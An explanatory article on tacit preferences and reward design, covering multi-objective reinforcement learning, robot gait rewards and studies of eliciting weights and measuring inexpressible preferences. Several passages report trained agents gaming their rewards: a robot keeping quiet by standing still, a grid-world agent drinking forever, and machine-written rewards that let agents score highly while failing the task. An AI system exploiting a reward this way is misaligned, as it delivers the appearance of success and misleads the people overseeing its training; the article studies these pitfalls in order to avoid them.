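# Tacit preferences over objectives: how they are elicited and represented when AI systems are trained

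## What a tacit preference is and how reward enters training

A tacit preference is one that a person reveals through choices or judgments but cannot fully state. Such preferences become a practical problem in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a high numerical score. Somebody has to supply that score, and if the person the system should serve cannot say what deserves a high one, the developers need another way to derive scores from that person's preferences.

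*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) describes a simulated humanoid in the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark set of control tasks. The task's score is a carefully designed linear combination of measurable factors, including moving speed and control force. An agent trained on it learns to run at the target speed, but in an unnatural way. The training worked, but the score has no term for looking human, so an ungainly run can earn as much as a graceful one.

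Anyone watching can see the fault, but correcting it through the score is harder because it would take a formula for human gait, specifying how far the arms swing, when the heel lands, how the hips turn, and how much weight each gets. Guan and colleagues attribute this difficulty to tacit knowledge about motion, which non-experts have but find hard to express in symbols. They see the same difficulty in dialogue and summarisation, where it is extremely hard to build a reward from explicit concepts alone.

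### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowing" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts how he opened a 1966 account of it with the example of recognizing a face. People can pick a familiar face out of a million, yet they usually cannot say how. The police of the time had a kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness could put together a likeness, and it worked only because the witness could match each drawing against a remembered face. Polanyi summed this up by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". The main idea behind learning from human judgment is the same. The witness produces a likeness by judging drawings that somebody else made, without having to describe the face.

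Tacit knowledge concerns what a person can recognise or do, and a tacit preference concerns what the person favours. The two usually go together, since an owner who prefers a natural walk has to be able to recognise one. The owner's preference is tacit if the owner's judgments are somewhat consistent but the owner can't fully put them into words. Shown two clips of the robot, the owner picks one and would pick much the same way next week, yet an engineer who followed the owner's description to the letter would still build walks that the owner rejects. If the judgments aren't consistent, there is no preference to find, because the choices are noise or the owner hasn't decided yet. Both the consistency of the judgments and how well they can be described vary by degree and from person to person. A physiotherapist, for example, can say much more about a gait than most owners can.

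Scholars have long disputed whether tacit knowledge can become explicit, and Chuma and colleagues set out five positions. Nonaka and Takeuchi, who studied knowledge in firms, held that metaphors, concepts and models can make tacit knowledge explicit. Tsoukas replied that people can display tacit knowledge but not convert it. Collins's answer is perhaps the most useful to a designer because it separates knowledge that stays tacit only because of how people happen to deal with one another from knowledge that sits in the body and knowledge that belongs to a community. If an owner has simply never mentioned that the baby sleeps next to the hallway, one good question will bring it out, but an owner who dislikes the rhythm of a walk may be unable to explain the dislike however well the engineer phrases the question.

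A person can state some preferences outright, such as that a robot should not bump into the furniture and should be back on its charger by six. An engineer can write these down as rules or as terms in a score. Other preferences appear only in judgments, as with the humanoid's run, where the person can say which of two clips looks better but little more. Guan and colleagues observe that users' objectives are often "neither completely explicit nor purely tacit". In their example, the owners of a household humanoid want it to walk more softly and with smaller steps while people sleep. The owners know how they want the walk to change, but they cannot say how soft is soft enough, or what else about the walk has to stay the same for it to keep looking natural.

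The in-between case matters because judgments are a slow way to convey something a person could simply say. A judgment on a pair of clips carries about one bit. Kambhampati had already made a broader complaint in a 2021 essay for Communications of the ACM. Learning from examples had succeeded on tacit tasks such as recognising faces, Kambhampati argued, but researchers had also used it where people have explicit knowledge and are willing to share it. Kambhampati compares this to joining a company, refusing all advice on its standard procedures and insisting on working them out by observation. The method that Guan and colleagues propose, which lets a user turn named properties such as softness up or down, seems to address that complaint.

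### Reward and return for a robot that walks at night

Suppose a small legged robot patrols a home at night, and its owner cares about speed and quietness. Each of these is an objective. The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action based on what it observes. A trajectory is a stretch of its behaviour, such as one night's walk, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. The reward function gives a numerical score at every step, and the return is the total of those scores over the trajectory. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

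With two objectives, each step's reward is a pair of numbers, one for speed and one for quietness. Mathematicians call such a list of numbers a vector. The return is then a vector as well:

v = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A vector is awkward to maximise. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why in terms of ordering. With a single reward, any policy is better than, worse than or equal to any other. With several, one policy may lead on speed and another on quietness, and nobody can rank the two without further information about how the objectives count against each other. Invented figures for four gaits show how far the returns alone can go:

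| Gait | Speed | Quietness | Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | Weighted sum, 0.8 and 0.2 | Weighted sum, 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Steady | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Clumsy | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Creeping | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 7.6 |

The steady gait beats the clumsy one on both speed and quietness, so the clumsy gait can be ruled out. The brisk, steady and creeping gaits form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that cannot improve on one objective without loss on another. To choose among them, someone has to supply a scalarisation, a way of turning the vector of returns into one number. The most common is a weighted sum, which multiplies the speed return by one weight and the quietness return by another and adds the results. The owner's preference enters only through these weights. Equal weights favour the steady gait, a weight of 0.8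 on speed favours the brisk one, and a weight of 0.8 on quietness favours the creeping one.

A weighted sum is the simplest case of a utility function, which is any function that gives a person's overall value for a vector of returns. Utility functions can also be non-linear. For example, an owner with a light sleeper in the house might reject every gait that scores below 5 on quietness and rank the rest by speed. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such a function has to be applied to the return for the whole trajectory, not to each step's reward. A weighted sum gives the same result whether the weights are applied before or after adding up the steps, but a limit on the whole night's noise doesn't determine whether a single footfall is acceptable. This complicates the algorithms, but non-linear functions can represent preferences that a weighted sum gets wrong.

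The same choice arises with real robots. Owners of aibo, Sony's robot dog, complain that it walks too loudly, and in *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) trained a quieter gait for it. Noise rises with speed because a faster robot has less time to slow its feet before they land. The team trained the gait in a simulator, using the speed of the feet at contact as a stand-in for the sound of footsteps. The reward had fourteen terms, each with its own coefficient. One term represented the owners' complaint as the square of a foot's velocity at contact, multiplied by minus 25.

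The team's first attempts either never settled or produced a robot that stayed quiet by standing still. They solved this by letting the robot learn to walk noisily under a penalty of minus 5, then increasing the penalty to minus 25 only once it could follow commands. The finished gait was quieter than both of Sony's commercial controllers, including the one for quiet walking, but it was the worst in the comparison at climbing slopes. Quietness reduced robustness, a third objective that an owner who asks for a quieter dog probably does not have in mind.

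### The decision maker and the moment of asking

Reinforcement learning with several objectives took part of its vocabulary from multi-criteria decision analysis, an older branch of operations research that studies such choices and took shape from the 1960s on. In that field, the decision maker is the person whose preferences settle a choice that the criteria leave open. In AI training, the decision maker is the person whose preferences the system should serve. For the night-walking robot, that is the owner, not the engineer who writes the reward.

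In practice, engineers often make this decision by default. Hayes and colleagues describe a usual routine in which an engineer assigns rewards and penalties, trains the agent, watches the result and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable, all while guessing at someone else's preferences. They say AI engineers should not have that responsibility when the decision is important.

Decision analysts sort their methods by when the decision maker's preferences come in. In some methods, the owner states preferences before the search as weights, which combine the objectives into a single score for an ordinary algorithm to optimize. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) defines such methods as assuming that the complete preferences are available at the outset, which suits tacit preferences badly because people can't readily state them. Ceyhan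 (2026), of the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, notes in *ParetoChat* that people express preferences in qualitative language while the software expects precise numbers. Even people who are willing to give weights find them hard to interpret, because their effect depends on the scales and units of the objectives. An owner who has never heard the robot at full speed on floorboards can also easily give weights that misdirect the search. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) see this danger in all methods of this kind in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*.

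The owner can also choose at the end. The algorithm computes the Pareto front, or an approximation of it, and the owner looks over the finished gaits and picks one. Nobody has to write down a utility function, which, as Hayes and colleagues put it, "remains implicit in the decision taken". This seems to suit tacit preferences, and *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) uses this approach partly because decision makers often cannot easily formalise what they want.

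But the final choice is itself hard. *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Ikenaga and Arai, 2024) gives the reason that "the decision-maker's preferences are generally tacit knowledge". The paper assumes this rather than demonstrating it, and infers the weights from a record of decisions. The assumption is consistent with other difficulties reported at this stage. Quadt and colleagues point out that computing the whole front takes a lot of computation and that a person struggles to pick from a large set. With many objectives, nearly every solution is Pareto optimal, so the front rules out few options. Some methods therefore reduce it to a small representative selection before presenting it to a person.

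The remaining possibility is to ask the owner during the search. The algorithm proposes a few gaits, the owner reacts, and the search moves towards what the owner seems to like. Quadt and colleagues favour this because the decision maker learns along the way which trade-offs exist and which wishes are feasible. It takes up the owner's time, so the form of the question matters. They argue that numerical ratings are too demanding, especially when the ratings have to stay consistent over a large set, and that it is much easier to say that one gait is better than another.

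Some interactive methods demand more of the person, such as a target level for each objective or a list of which objectives should improve and which may get worse. Ceyhan thinks these requests can be unintuitive for non-specialists. Asking for preferences along the way also makes it harder to tell whether a method is finding a preference or forming one. After watching thirty gaits, an owner may want one they would have passed over on the first evening.

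Whichever moment the developers choose, they still have to decide what evidence of the preference to collect, such as a demonstration of the walk, a choice between two clips, an instruction in words, or a judgment of a named property like softness. They also have to decide how to store what they learn so that a policy can train on it. A pair of weights is compact and anyone can read it, but it can represent only a preference about objectives that somebody has already named and measured. A neural network that predicts the owner's judgments or an example motion for the robot to imitate can capture more of the preference, but neither gives the owner a description of it in words.

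## What reward weights express and what they leave out

Two weights, one on speed and one on quietness, are easy to read. The rewards that engineers use to train walking robots are longer, and their weights are much harder to interpret. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, print one for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. An expert designed it by hand, and Chen and colleagues use it as the benchmark for their own method, which learns a reward from a language model's comparisons of trajectories. The expert's reward adds up ten terms at every step:

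| Term | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | Closeness to the commanded forward and sideways velocity, from 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
| Turn tracking | Closeness to the commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | Square of the body's up-and-down velocity | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch | Square of the rate at which the body tips | −0.05 |
| Joint torques | Sum of squared torques | −0.00001 |
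| Joint accelerations | Sum of squared accelerations | −0.00000025 |
| Collision | 1 if a thigh or calf hits something | −1.0 |
| Joint limits | 1 if a joint leaves its permitted range | −10 |
| Feet air time | Time the feet spend off the ground | 1.0 |
| Action smoothing | Squared change in the action since the last step | −0.01 |

These weights make little sense as a list of priorities. The weight on vertical velocity is 200,000 times the weight on torque, but that doesn't mean the expert cares 200,000 times more about bobbing than about effort. The torque weight is tiny because squared torques are large numbers. If the body moves up and down at 0.1 metres per second, the penalty is 0.1 squared times 2, or 0.02 points. If each of the robot's twelve joints exerts 13 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to about 2,000, and multiplying by the weight of 0.00001 also gives a penalty of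 about 0.02 points. If the engineer measured torque in newton-centimetres, every squared torque would be 10,000 times larger, and the weight would have to shrink to 0.000000001 for training to go exactly as before.

A weight therefore reflects both importance and the units and typical size of the quantity it multiplies. To see how much a term matters, one has to multiply its weight by how much the quantity varies between the gaits the robot might use.

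Part of the preference is expressed in the reward terms themselves rather than in their weights. The velocity-tracking term is exp(−e²/σ), where e is the gap between the commanded and actual velocity and σ sets the tolerance. With σ at 0.25, the value Chen and colleagues use in their evaluation, a robot that is off by 0.1 metres per second earns 96% of the term's maximum reward, and one that is off by 0.5 earns 37%. An owner who minds small errors but regards all large ones as equally bad needs a smaller σ, and changing the term's weight of 1.0 won't have the same effect.

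Some weights may not have been chosen deliberately by anyone. Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, trained the same robot with a different reward. Their weights on vertical velocity, roll and pitch, joint acceleration and action smoothing match the expert's exactly, but their torque weight is 20 times larger. They kept the training environment's default scales because these already produced a working walk, and they warn against reading the resulting totals as a measure of importance. When they multiplied stability and efficiency by two to five relative to tracking, the robot walked worse.

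The terms also differ in whether they express what an owner wants or help the robot learn. An owner wants the robot to go where the command sends it and may want it to move steadily and save its battery. No owner wants its feet to spend more time in the air, but the air-time term rewards proper steps, which helps the robot learn to walk. Engineers call adding terms like this reward shaping. Mousa and colleagues separate shaping terms from the objectives that a user can adjust, but the two are often listed together and look alike.

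It isn't always clear whether a reward term expresses what the owner wants or only helps the robot learn. The penalty on joint limits protects the motors, which the owner has probably never thought about but would care about if they broke. The penalty on aibo's foot speed expressed what its owners wanted, but the team started it low only so that the robot could learn to walk. A rough test is whether the owner would still want the term for a robot that already walks well.

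### A preference that no weights select

Suppose the engineer removes the shaping terms and scores speed and quietness on sensible scales from 0 to 10. The next step is usually to find weights that add up to 1 and match the owner's preference, an approach that Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call linear scalarisation. But for some preferences, no such weights exist. Three invented gaits are enough to show it:

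| Gait | Speed | Quietness | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Middle | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Creeping | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 2 |

No weight on speed makes the middle gait score highest. If that weight is w, the brisk gait scores 2 + 8w and the creeping gait scores 10 − 8w. These two scores always add up to 12, so at least one of them is 6 or more, while the middle gait always scores 5.5.

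But the middle gait is on the Pareto front, since neither of the others beats it on both objectives, and an owner could reasonably want it. On a graph of speed against quietness, it lies just below the straight line from the brisk gait to the creeping one, which passes through (6, 6). Weighted sums can select only what Mousa and colleagues call the "supported" part of the front, which leaves out dips like this one. If the middle gait scored 6.5 on both objectives, equal weights would select it. The engineer usually can't tell which case applies before training, because the shape of the front is still unknown.

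A non-linear utility function can select the middle gait. The simplest one takes the lower of the two scores, which gives 5.5 for the middle gait and 2 for each of the others. It suits an owner who thinks a robot is only as good as its worst feature. It still has the problem of units, though, because comparing the two scores makes sense only if a 5 for speed is about as good as a 5 for quietness.

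Running the brisk gait one night and the creeping gait the next averages 6 on speed and 6 on quietness, which beats the middle gait on both. Alternating is therefore better if the owner cares only about averages over many nights. But an owner who sleeps lightly will lie awake on every brisk night, and the quiet night that follows doesn't make up for the lost sleep.

The engineer and the owner disagree about when to apply the utility function. The engineer averages each score across the nights and then takes the lower average, which is 6. The owner takes the lower score each night, which is always 2, so alternating averages 2, compared with 5.5 for the middle gait. Someone who wants every night to be tolerable would refuse to alternate, without being inconsistent.

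People's judgments sometimes depend on the worst attribute. In *Multiattribute judgment*, Birnbaum (2021) asked participants whether they would accept a new COVID-19 vaccine and varied its price, risk and effectiveness. Models with constant weights did not fit the answers, and a model that singles out the lowest-valued attribute fitted better. Deciding whether to accept a vaccine is very different from judging gaits, but Birnbaum notes that earlier research on similar judgments had similar results. Chen and colleagues concede that combining their objectives linearly "may limit expressiveness".

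### From weights to behaviour

An engineer sets the weights, but the behaviour comes out of training, and a large change in a weight can have no effect while a small one changes the behaviour completely. In the three-gait example, every weight on speed above 0.5 produces the brisk gait, so an owner who lowers the weight from 0.9 to 0.6 will notice no difference. Lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 switches the robot from its fastest walk to its quietest.

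Experiments with the Go2 show a milder form of the first effect. Mousa and colleagues ran a policy that takes the weights as an input under 100 different weightings of tracking, stability and efficiency. When they compared exact scores, 67 of the resulting behaviours were undominated. That number fell to 37 when they ignored differences of up to 1%, and to 14 at 3%, so many different weightings had led to nearly the same walk. Chen and colleagues found that large but quite different weights on velocity, or on stability, produced similar scores. They conclude that knowing which objectives deserve the larger weights matters most, which helps anyone who can't give exact numbers.

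The behaviour a reward produces also depends on the learning algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

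Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such rewards. One of them led to an average total performance of between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8. This case was extreme, but when they ranked all the rewards by performance, the rankings under different discount factors were barely correlated (0.04 to 0.12). Anyone who judges a set of weights by the behaviour it produces is therefore also judging the algorithm's settings.

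### Trial and error, by hand and by machine

Designers commonly adjust reward weights until the result looks acceptable, because it is so hard to predict behaviour from the weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications about self-driving cars that describe how their rewards were chosen. In all eight, researchers had tuned the weights or attributes of a linear reward in this way. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

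Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward for Hungry Thirsty in an hour. The intended behaviour was optimal under 83% of the final rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% of participants had specified a different task from the one they intended, even though they had only four numbers to choose. Many had also fitted the reward to their algorithm. Of the 22 who could be assessed, 15 had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

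The main cause of the wrong rewards was that participants misunderstood how the agent uses the numbers. Most (83%) rated each state by how good it seemed. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best state, −1 to being both, as the worst, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, as fairly good. These numbers are sensible as ratings, but the agent collects the reward again at every step, so it can stay at the water, drink forever and earn about 0.3 each time without risking the walk to the food. People who treat rewards as ratings and overlook that they accumulate will tend to get them wrong.

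Language models have since taken over much of this work. In systems such as Eureka, a language model writes the reward as code, an algorithm trains policies on it, and the language model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, says that such rewards are typically far better than human-written ones.

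The same benchmark study found that each additional round of revision helps less. It suggests this is because most of the rewards are still weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined machine-written rewards from two systems, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks for robot hands. It found that 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's gave no useful learning signal, and that 10.4% of Eureka's and 4.7% of URDP's let the agent collect a high reward while failing the task.

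Better search doesn't add a preference that nobody has put into the score. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated how naturally the trained robots moved in video clips. On a set of humanoid tasks, 70 of 73 ratings were zero. Nine policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The team also scripted one humanoid that hopped backwards and another that rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward.

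The study had only two raters, both from the research team, but the result is lopsided enough that other viewers would probably agree. The raters agreed less with each other about naturalness in general (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed its task (0.83), as one would expect if naturalness is a tacit preference that people only partly share.

### Asking people for weights

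The engineer could stop guessing and ask the decision maker for the weights. Decision analysts have done this for decades, usually after rescaling each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 100. This makes the right weight depend on the range of the options. If the range of an attribute doubles, each point on its scale covers twice as much as before, so its weight should double relative to the others. In general, if the weights add up to 1 and the range of one attribute grows by a factor of T, its weight w should become

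w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

provided that equal steps on the attribute are equally valuable.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, tested whether people follow this rule. Students at the University of Southern California weighted six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a gas plant. They then weighted them again after the range of one attribute had changed. For example, the maximum number of break-ins a year at the apartments went from 20 to 15, or from 15 to 20. The instructions told students to take ranges into account. Twenty students completed both problems, which gave 40 revised weights. Only one was correct. Nineteen had moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction, and five had not moved.

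The required changes were small, so Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt made the problem as simple as they could. They described three cars by mileage and weight, and said that mileage was twice as important, giving it a weight of 0.667. Then they supposed that every car's mileage doubled. By the formula, the weight on mileage should rise to 0.8. Of 34 students, 24 said it should stay the same, and five gave the right answer. The researchers suspect that people treat importance as a stable property of an attribute, whatever the options are, as when someone says that money always comes first.

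Swing weighting is the usual remedy. The analyst asks the owner to imagine a robot with the worst available score on every attribute, such as one that takes ten minutes to patrol the house and makes 60 decibels of noise. The owner chooses which attribute to improve first to its best available level, here six minutes or 40 decibels, and that attribute gets a weight of 100. The owner then rates the other improvement relative to the first. If it is half as valuable, it gets a weight of 50. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The questions never use the word "importance", and the owner has to consider the ranges to answer them.

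Swing weighting only partly corrects people's tendency to ignore an attribute's range when they weight it. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared it with direct questions about importance and with questions about exact trade-offs, such as how much extra noise would cancel out a minute saved. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the results on an index where 0 means that people ignore the range and 1 means that they adjust perfectly. Direct questions scored 0.12, swing weighting scored 0.62, and trade-off questions scored between 0.63 and 0.78. However, Fischer also found that trade-off questions introduced a bias by giving more weight to the most important attribute than the other methods did.

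Monat thinks that swing weighting works against how people think. In one example, a buyer gives price 70% of the weight and chooses between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretching those prices over the whole scale makes a trivial difference look enormous, and the cheapest car wins even though it is the worst or joint worst on everything else. If the weight on price is lowered as much as people manage to with swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat would rather let people keep their importance weights and fix the ends of each scale in advance. For price, the ends would be what the buyer considers an excellent price and a terrible one.

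Monat tried both procedures on 42 students and staff, using similar cars. With fixed scales, everyone's scores ranked the middle-priced car above the cheapest one, as expected from its better features. With swing weights, six people's scores reversed that order. Two thirds of the participants preferred giving importance weights. Monat had chosen cases where stretched scales would do badly, so the test doesn't show that fixed scales are better in general.

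Another advantage of fixed scales for a robot is that its owner can say before training how loud is unbearable. Swing weighting needs the best and worst available gaits, which nobody knows at that point.

Weights can also be inferred from judgments. The decision maker rates whole options, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce those ratings. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber found that regression weights also adjusted too little when an attribute's range changed, but the bias was smaller than for weights people stated directly as ratios. This suggests that people take the range into account more fully when they judge whole options than when they state weights directly.

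Engineers find it just as hard to write down weights that agree with a set of judgments. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing craft. The participants watched 15 pairs of clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After each change, they could see which landing in each pair had the higher return. The five participants who had only this feedback changed the weights about 50 times on average, and craft trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts.

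The other six also saw a single number for how well their weights agreed with the expert, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Their craft landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, and they found the work less taxing, although they still made about 44 changes. The groups were tiny and the results varied a lot within each, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the expert's judgments were the same for both groups, and the difference came from help in turning them into weights. Muslimani and colleagues then skipped the manual step and trained a reward directly on the judgments.

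### Why engineers keep using weights

People still use reward weights partly because they can inspect them. An owner who reads the ten terms in the Go2's reward function can see that none of them covers the sound of its feet, and can object before training starts. Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) developed eight sanity checks for finding flaws in a reward function, regardless of which algorithm will later optimise it. A neural network that has learned to predict the owner's choices may have the same gap, but nobody can find it by reading the network's parameters.

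Weights also take little effort to provide, because they need no demonstrations or labelled clips. They are easy to adjust, as when the aibo team increased one penalty to get a quieter walk. Each change may require new training, but the owner doesn't have to judge another few hundred clips.

Rough weights are often good enough. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's experiment, 39 of the 40 revised weights were wrong, but using them instead of the correct ones changed the best option in only three cases. However, the students were choosing from only five apartments or five sites. A robot's learning algorithm searches through a vast number of possible gaits and may well find one that exploits errors in the weights, so the experiment is weaker evidence that rough weights are good enough for robots.

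Weights can't supply an objective that nobody has measured, such as moving naturally, but methods that learn objectives from judgments can still use weights to combine them. Chen and colleagues learn separate scores for velocity, stability and smoothness, and add them up with weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 on flat ground. On stairs, they raise the weight on smoothness to 0.25 to prevent stumbling. They chose all these weights by hand.

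## How much of a preference can be put into words

An engineer can always add another term to a reward, or another line to a written description of good behaviour, but could a long enough list cover everything people favour? In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what such lists miss. They studied texts rather than robots because people have left an enormous record of which texts they prefer.

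The record holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments come from choices people made outside the study, such as an editor putting an article on a homepage, a programmer merging someone else's code, or a reader upvoting a joke. About 16 million of the judgments are individual decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are mostly totals of votes, likes and other engagement. Spangher and colleagues turned the record into 42 prediction tasks, in which a model has to tell the texts people chose from the ones they passed over.

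### Checks, criteria and a trained network

The team compared three models. The simplest uses only executable checks, which are programs that take a text and return a number. For code, one check counts the tests that go from failing to passing. For fiction, one measures paragraph structure and verb density as a rough stand-in for rising action.

The next model adds written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for answers to mathematical questions. A language model reads each text and scores it on each criterion as 1, 0.5, 0 or not applicable. Another model learns how to combine the scores into a prediction. Some criteria came from automated searches, in which a language model compares chosen and rejected texts and proposes what distinguishes them. Others came from a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules.

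The team trained the full model, an eight-billion-parameter network, directly on the texts and choices, much as developers train reward models on comparisons. They trained it with and without the criterion scores and kept whichever version predicted better.

The verifiability gap is how much the written criteria improve on the checks. It covers preferences that people can put into words but no program can check. The articulability gap is how much the full model improves on the written criteria. It covers shared preferences that show in people's choices but not in any criterion the team could find. Hand-written rewards for walking robots consist entirely of executable checks, so they can miss preferences in either gap.

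Spangher and colleagues measure prediction by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen story that readers upvoted heavily than to a randomly chosen one that they didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

One task uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in reply to a prompt. The checks reached an AUC of 0.609, the written criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Guessing would score 0.5, so the full model improves on it by 0.292 and the criteria by 0.165, which is 57% of the full model's improvement. The other 43% is the articulability gap, as a share of that improvement.

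### Which preferences fit into words

The same calculation gives very different answers for different tasks:

| Task | Who chose | Checks | Checks and criteria | Full model | Share that the criteria capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | Readers | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of papers | Other researchers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes on mathematical answers | Forum users | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
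| Joke upvotes | Readers | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Accepted programming answers | The person who asked | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Public comments that got a response | Government agencies | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Yearly list of the best very short stories | Guest editors | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | All of it |

Across 19 tasks, the gap averaged 39% in both peer review and creative writing. It averaged between 11% and 15% in humour, code, public comments, mathematics and press releases. Developers most often train on automatic checks alone in mathematics and code, yet the gap reached 26% for one mathematical task and 28% for one coding task.

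The result for humour surprised the team, who had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to explain. Two of the best criteria were how shareable a joke is and whether it misdirects the reader before a reveal. But in a typical humour task, a program could capture only about 30% of the predictable preference. The word "misdirection" is enough instruction for a judge that already understands jokes, and the language model that applied the criterion was trained on many. Whether a preference is articulable therefore depends on the judge. A criterion such as "walks as if someone were asleep next door" would count as articulated if some judge could apply it to a video, even though no engineer could turn it into a formula.

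The gap also varied with who made the choice. Expert selections from a pool, such as prizes and bounties, had the smallest gaps, with a median of 0.022 AUC. The median was 0.044 for accept-or-reject decisions and 0.047 for community votes. The gap tended to be larger when a judgment combined more people's views (a rank correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this to Collins's idea of tacit knowledge that belongs to a community. According to the comparison by Chuma and colleagues, Collins does not expect anyone to make this kind of knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future. Part of the pattern may have a more ordinary explanation. Experts who have to defend their selections may rely on reasons they can state. Their selections are also hard for any model to predict, which leaves less room for a gap.

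The gap was also larger for judgments of a whole composition for its own sake, such as a story or a paper (30% on average), than for judgments of an answer to a stated problem (13%). This difference bears more directly on gaits, because an owner who watches a robot walk is judging something closer to a composition. The team noticed it only after seeing the results, and jokes don't fit the pattern, so it still needs to be tested.

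### Attempts to explain the gap away

Missed criteria are unlikely to explain the gap on the story task. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at 0.668. To estimate what they had not yet found, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology, where biologists use the share of first-time catches in a new sample to estimate how many species remain unseen. They kept finding new criteria, but the later ones added almost nothing. To close the gap for stories, a single undiscovered criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the best whole round of searching did. The same estimate does not rule out that more searching would close the gap in four other tasks, including predicting which papers a conference selects for special presentation and which articles BBC readers read most.

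Changing the judge or its instructions made little difference, which suggests that the main problem was not a judge applying good criteria badly. Rewriting the instructions to suit each judge raised the AUC by at most 0.05, and by that much only in peer review. Results from seven judges of different sizes and makers differed by at most 0.031 on two question-and-answer tasks. Combining all seven improved on the best single judge by about 0.005, and many other ways of combining the scores brought no real gain.

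Spurious cues are a more serious problem. A network trained on votes can pick up anything that predicts them, even features unrelated to quality. For stories, Spangher and colleagues listed 70 such features, including very short paragraphs and blank lines, and removed whatever those features could account for from the full model's scores. The model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above that of the written criteria. But across the 13 tasks where they ran this test, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three. They consider the test too strict because it also removes real quality that happens to go with a listed feature, as when a longer story is also better. That objection is fair, but the size of the gap in the other ten tasks remains unsettled.

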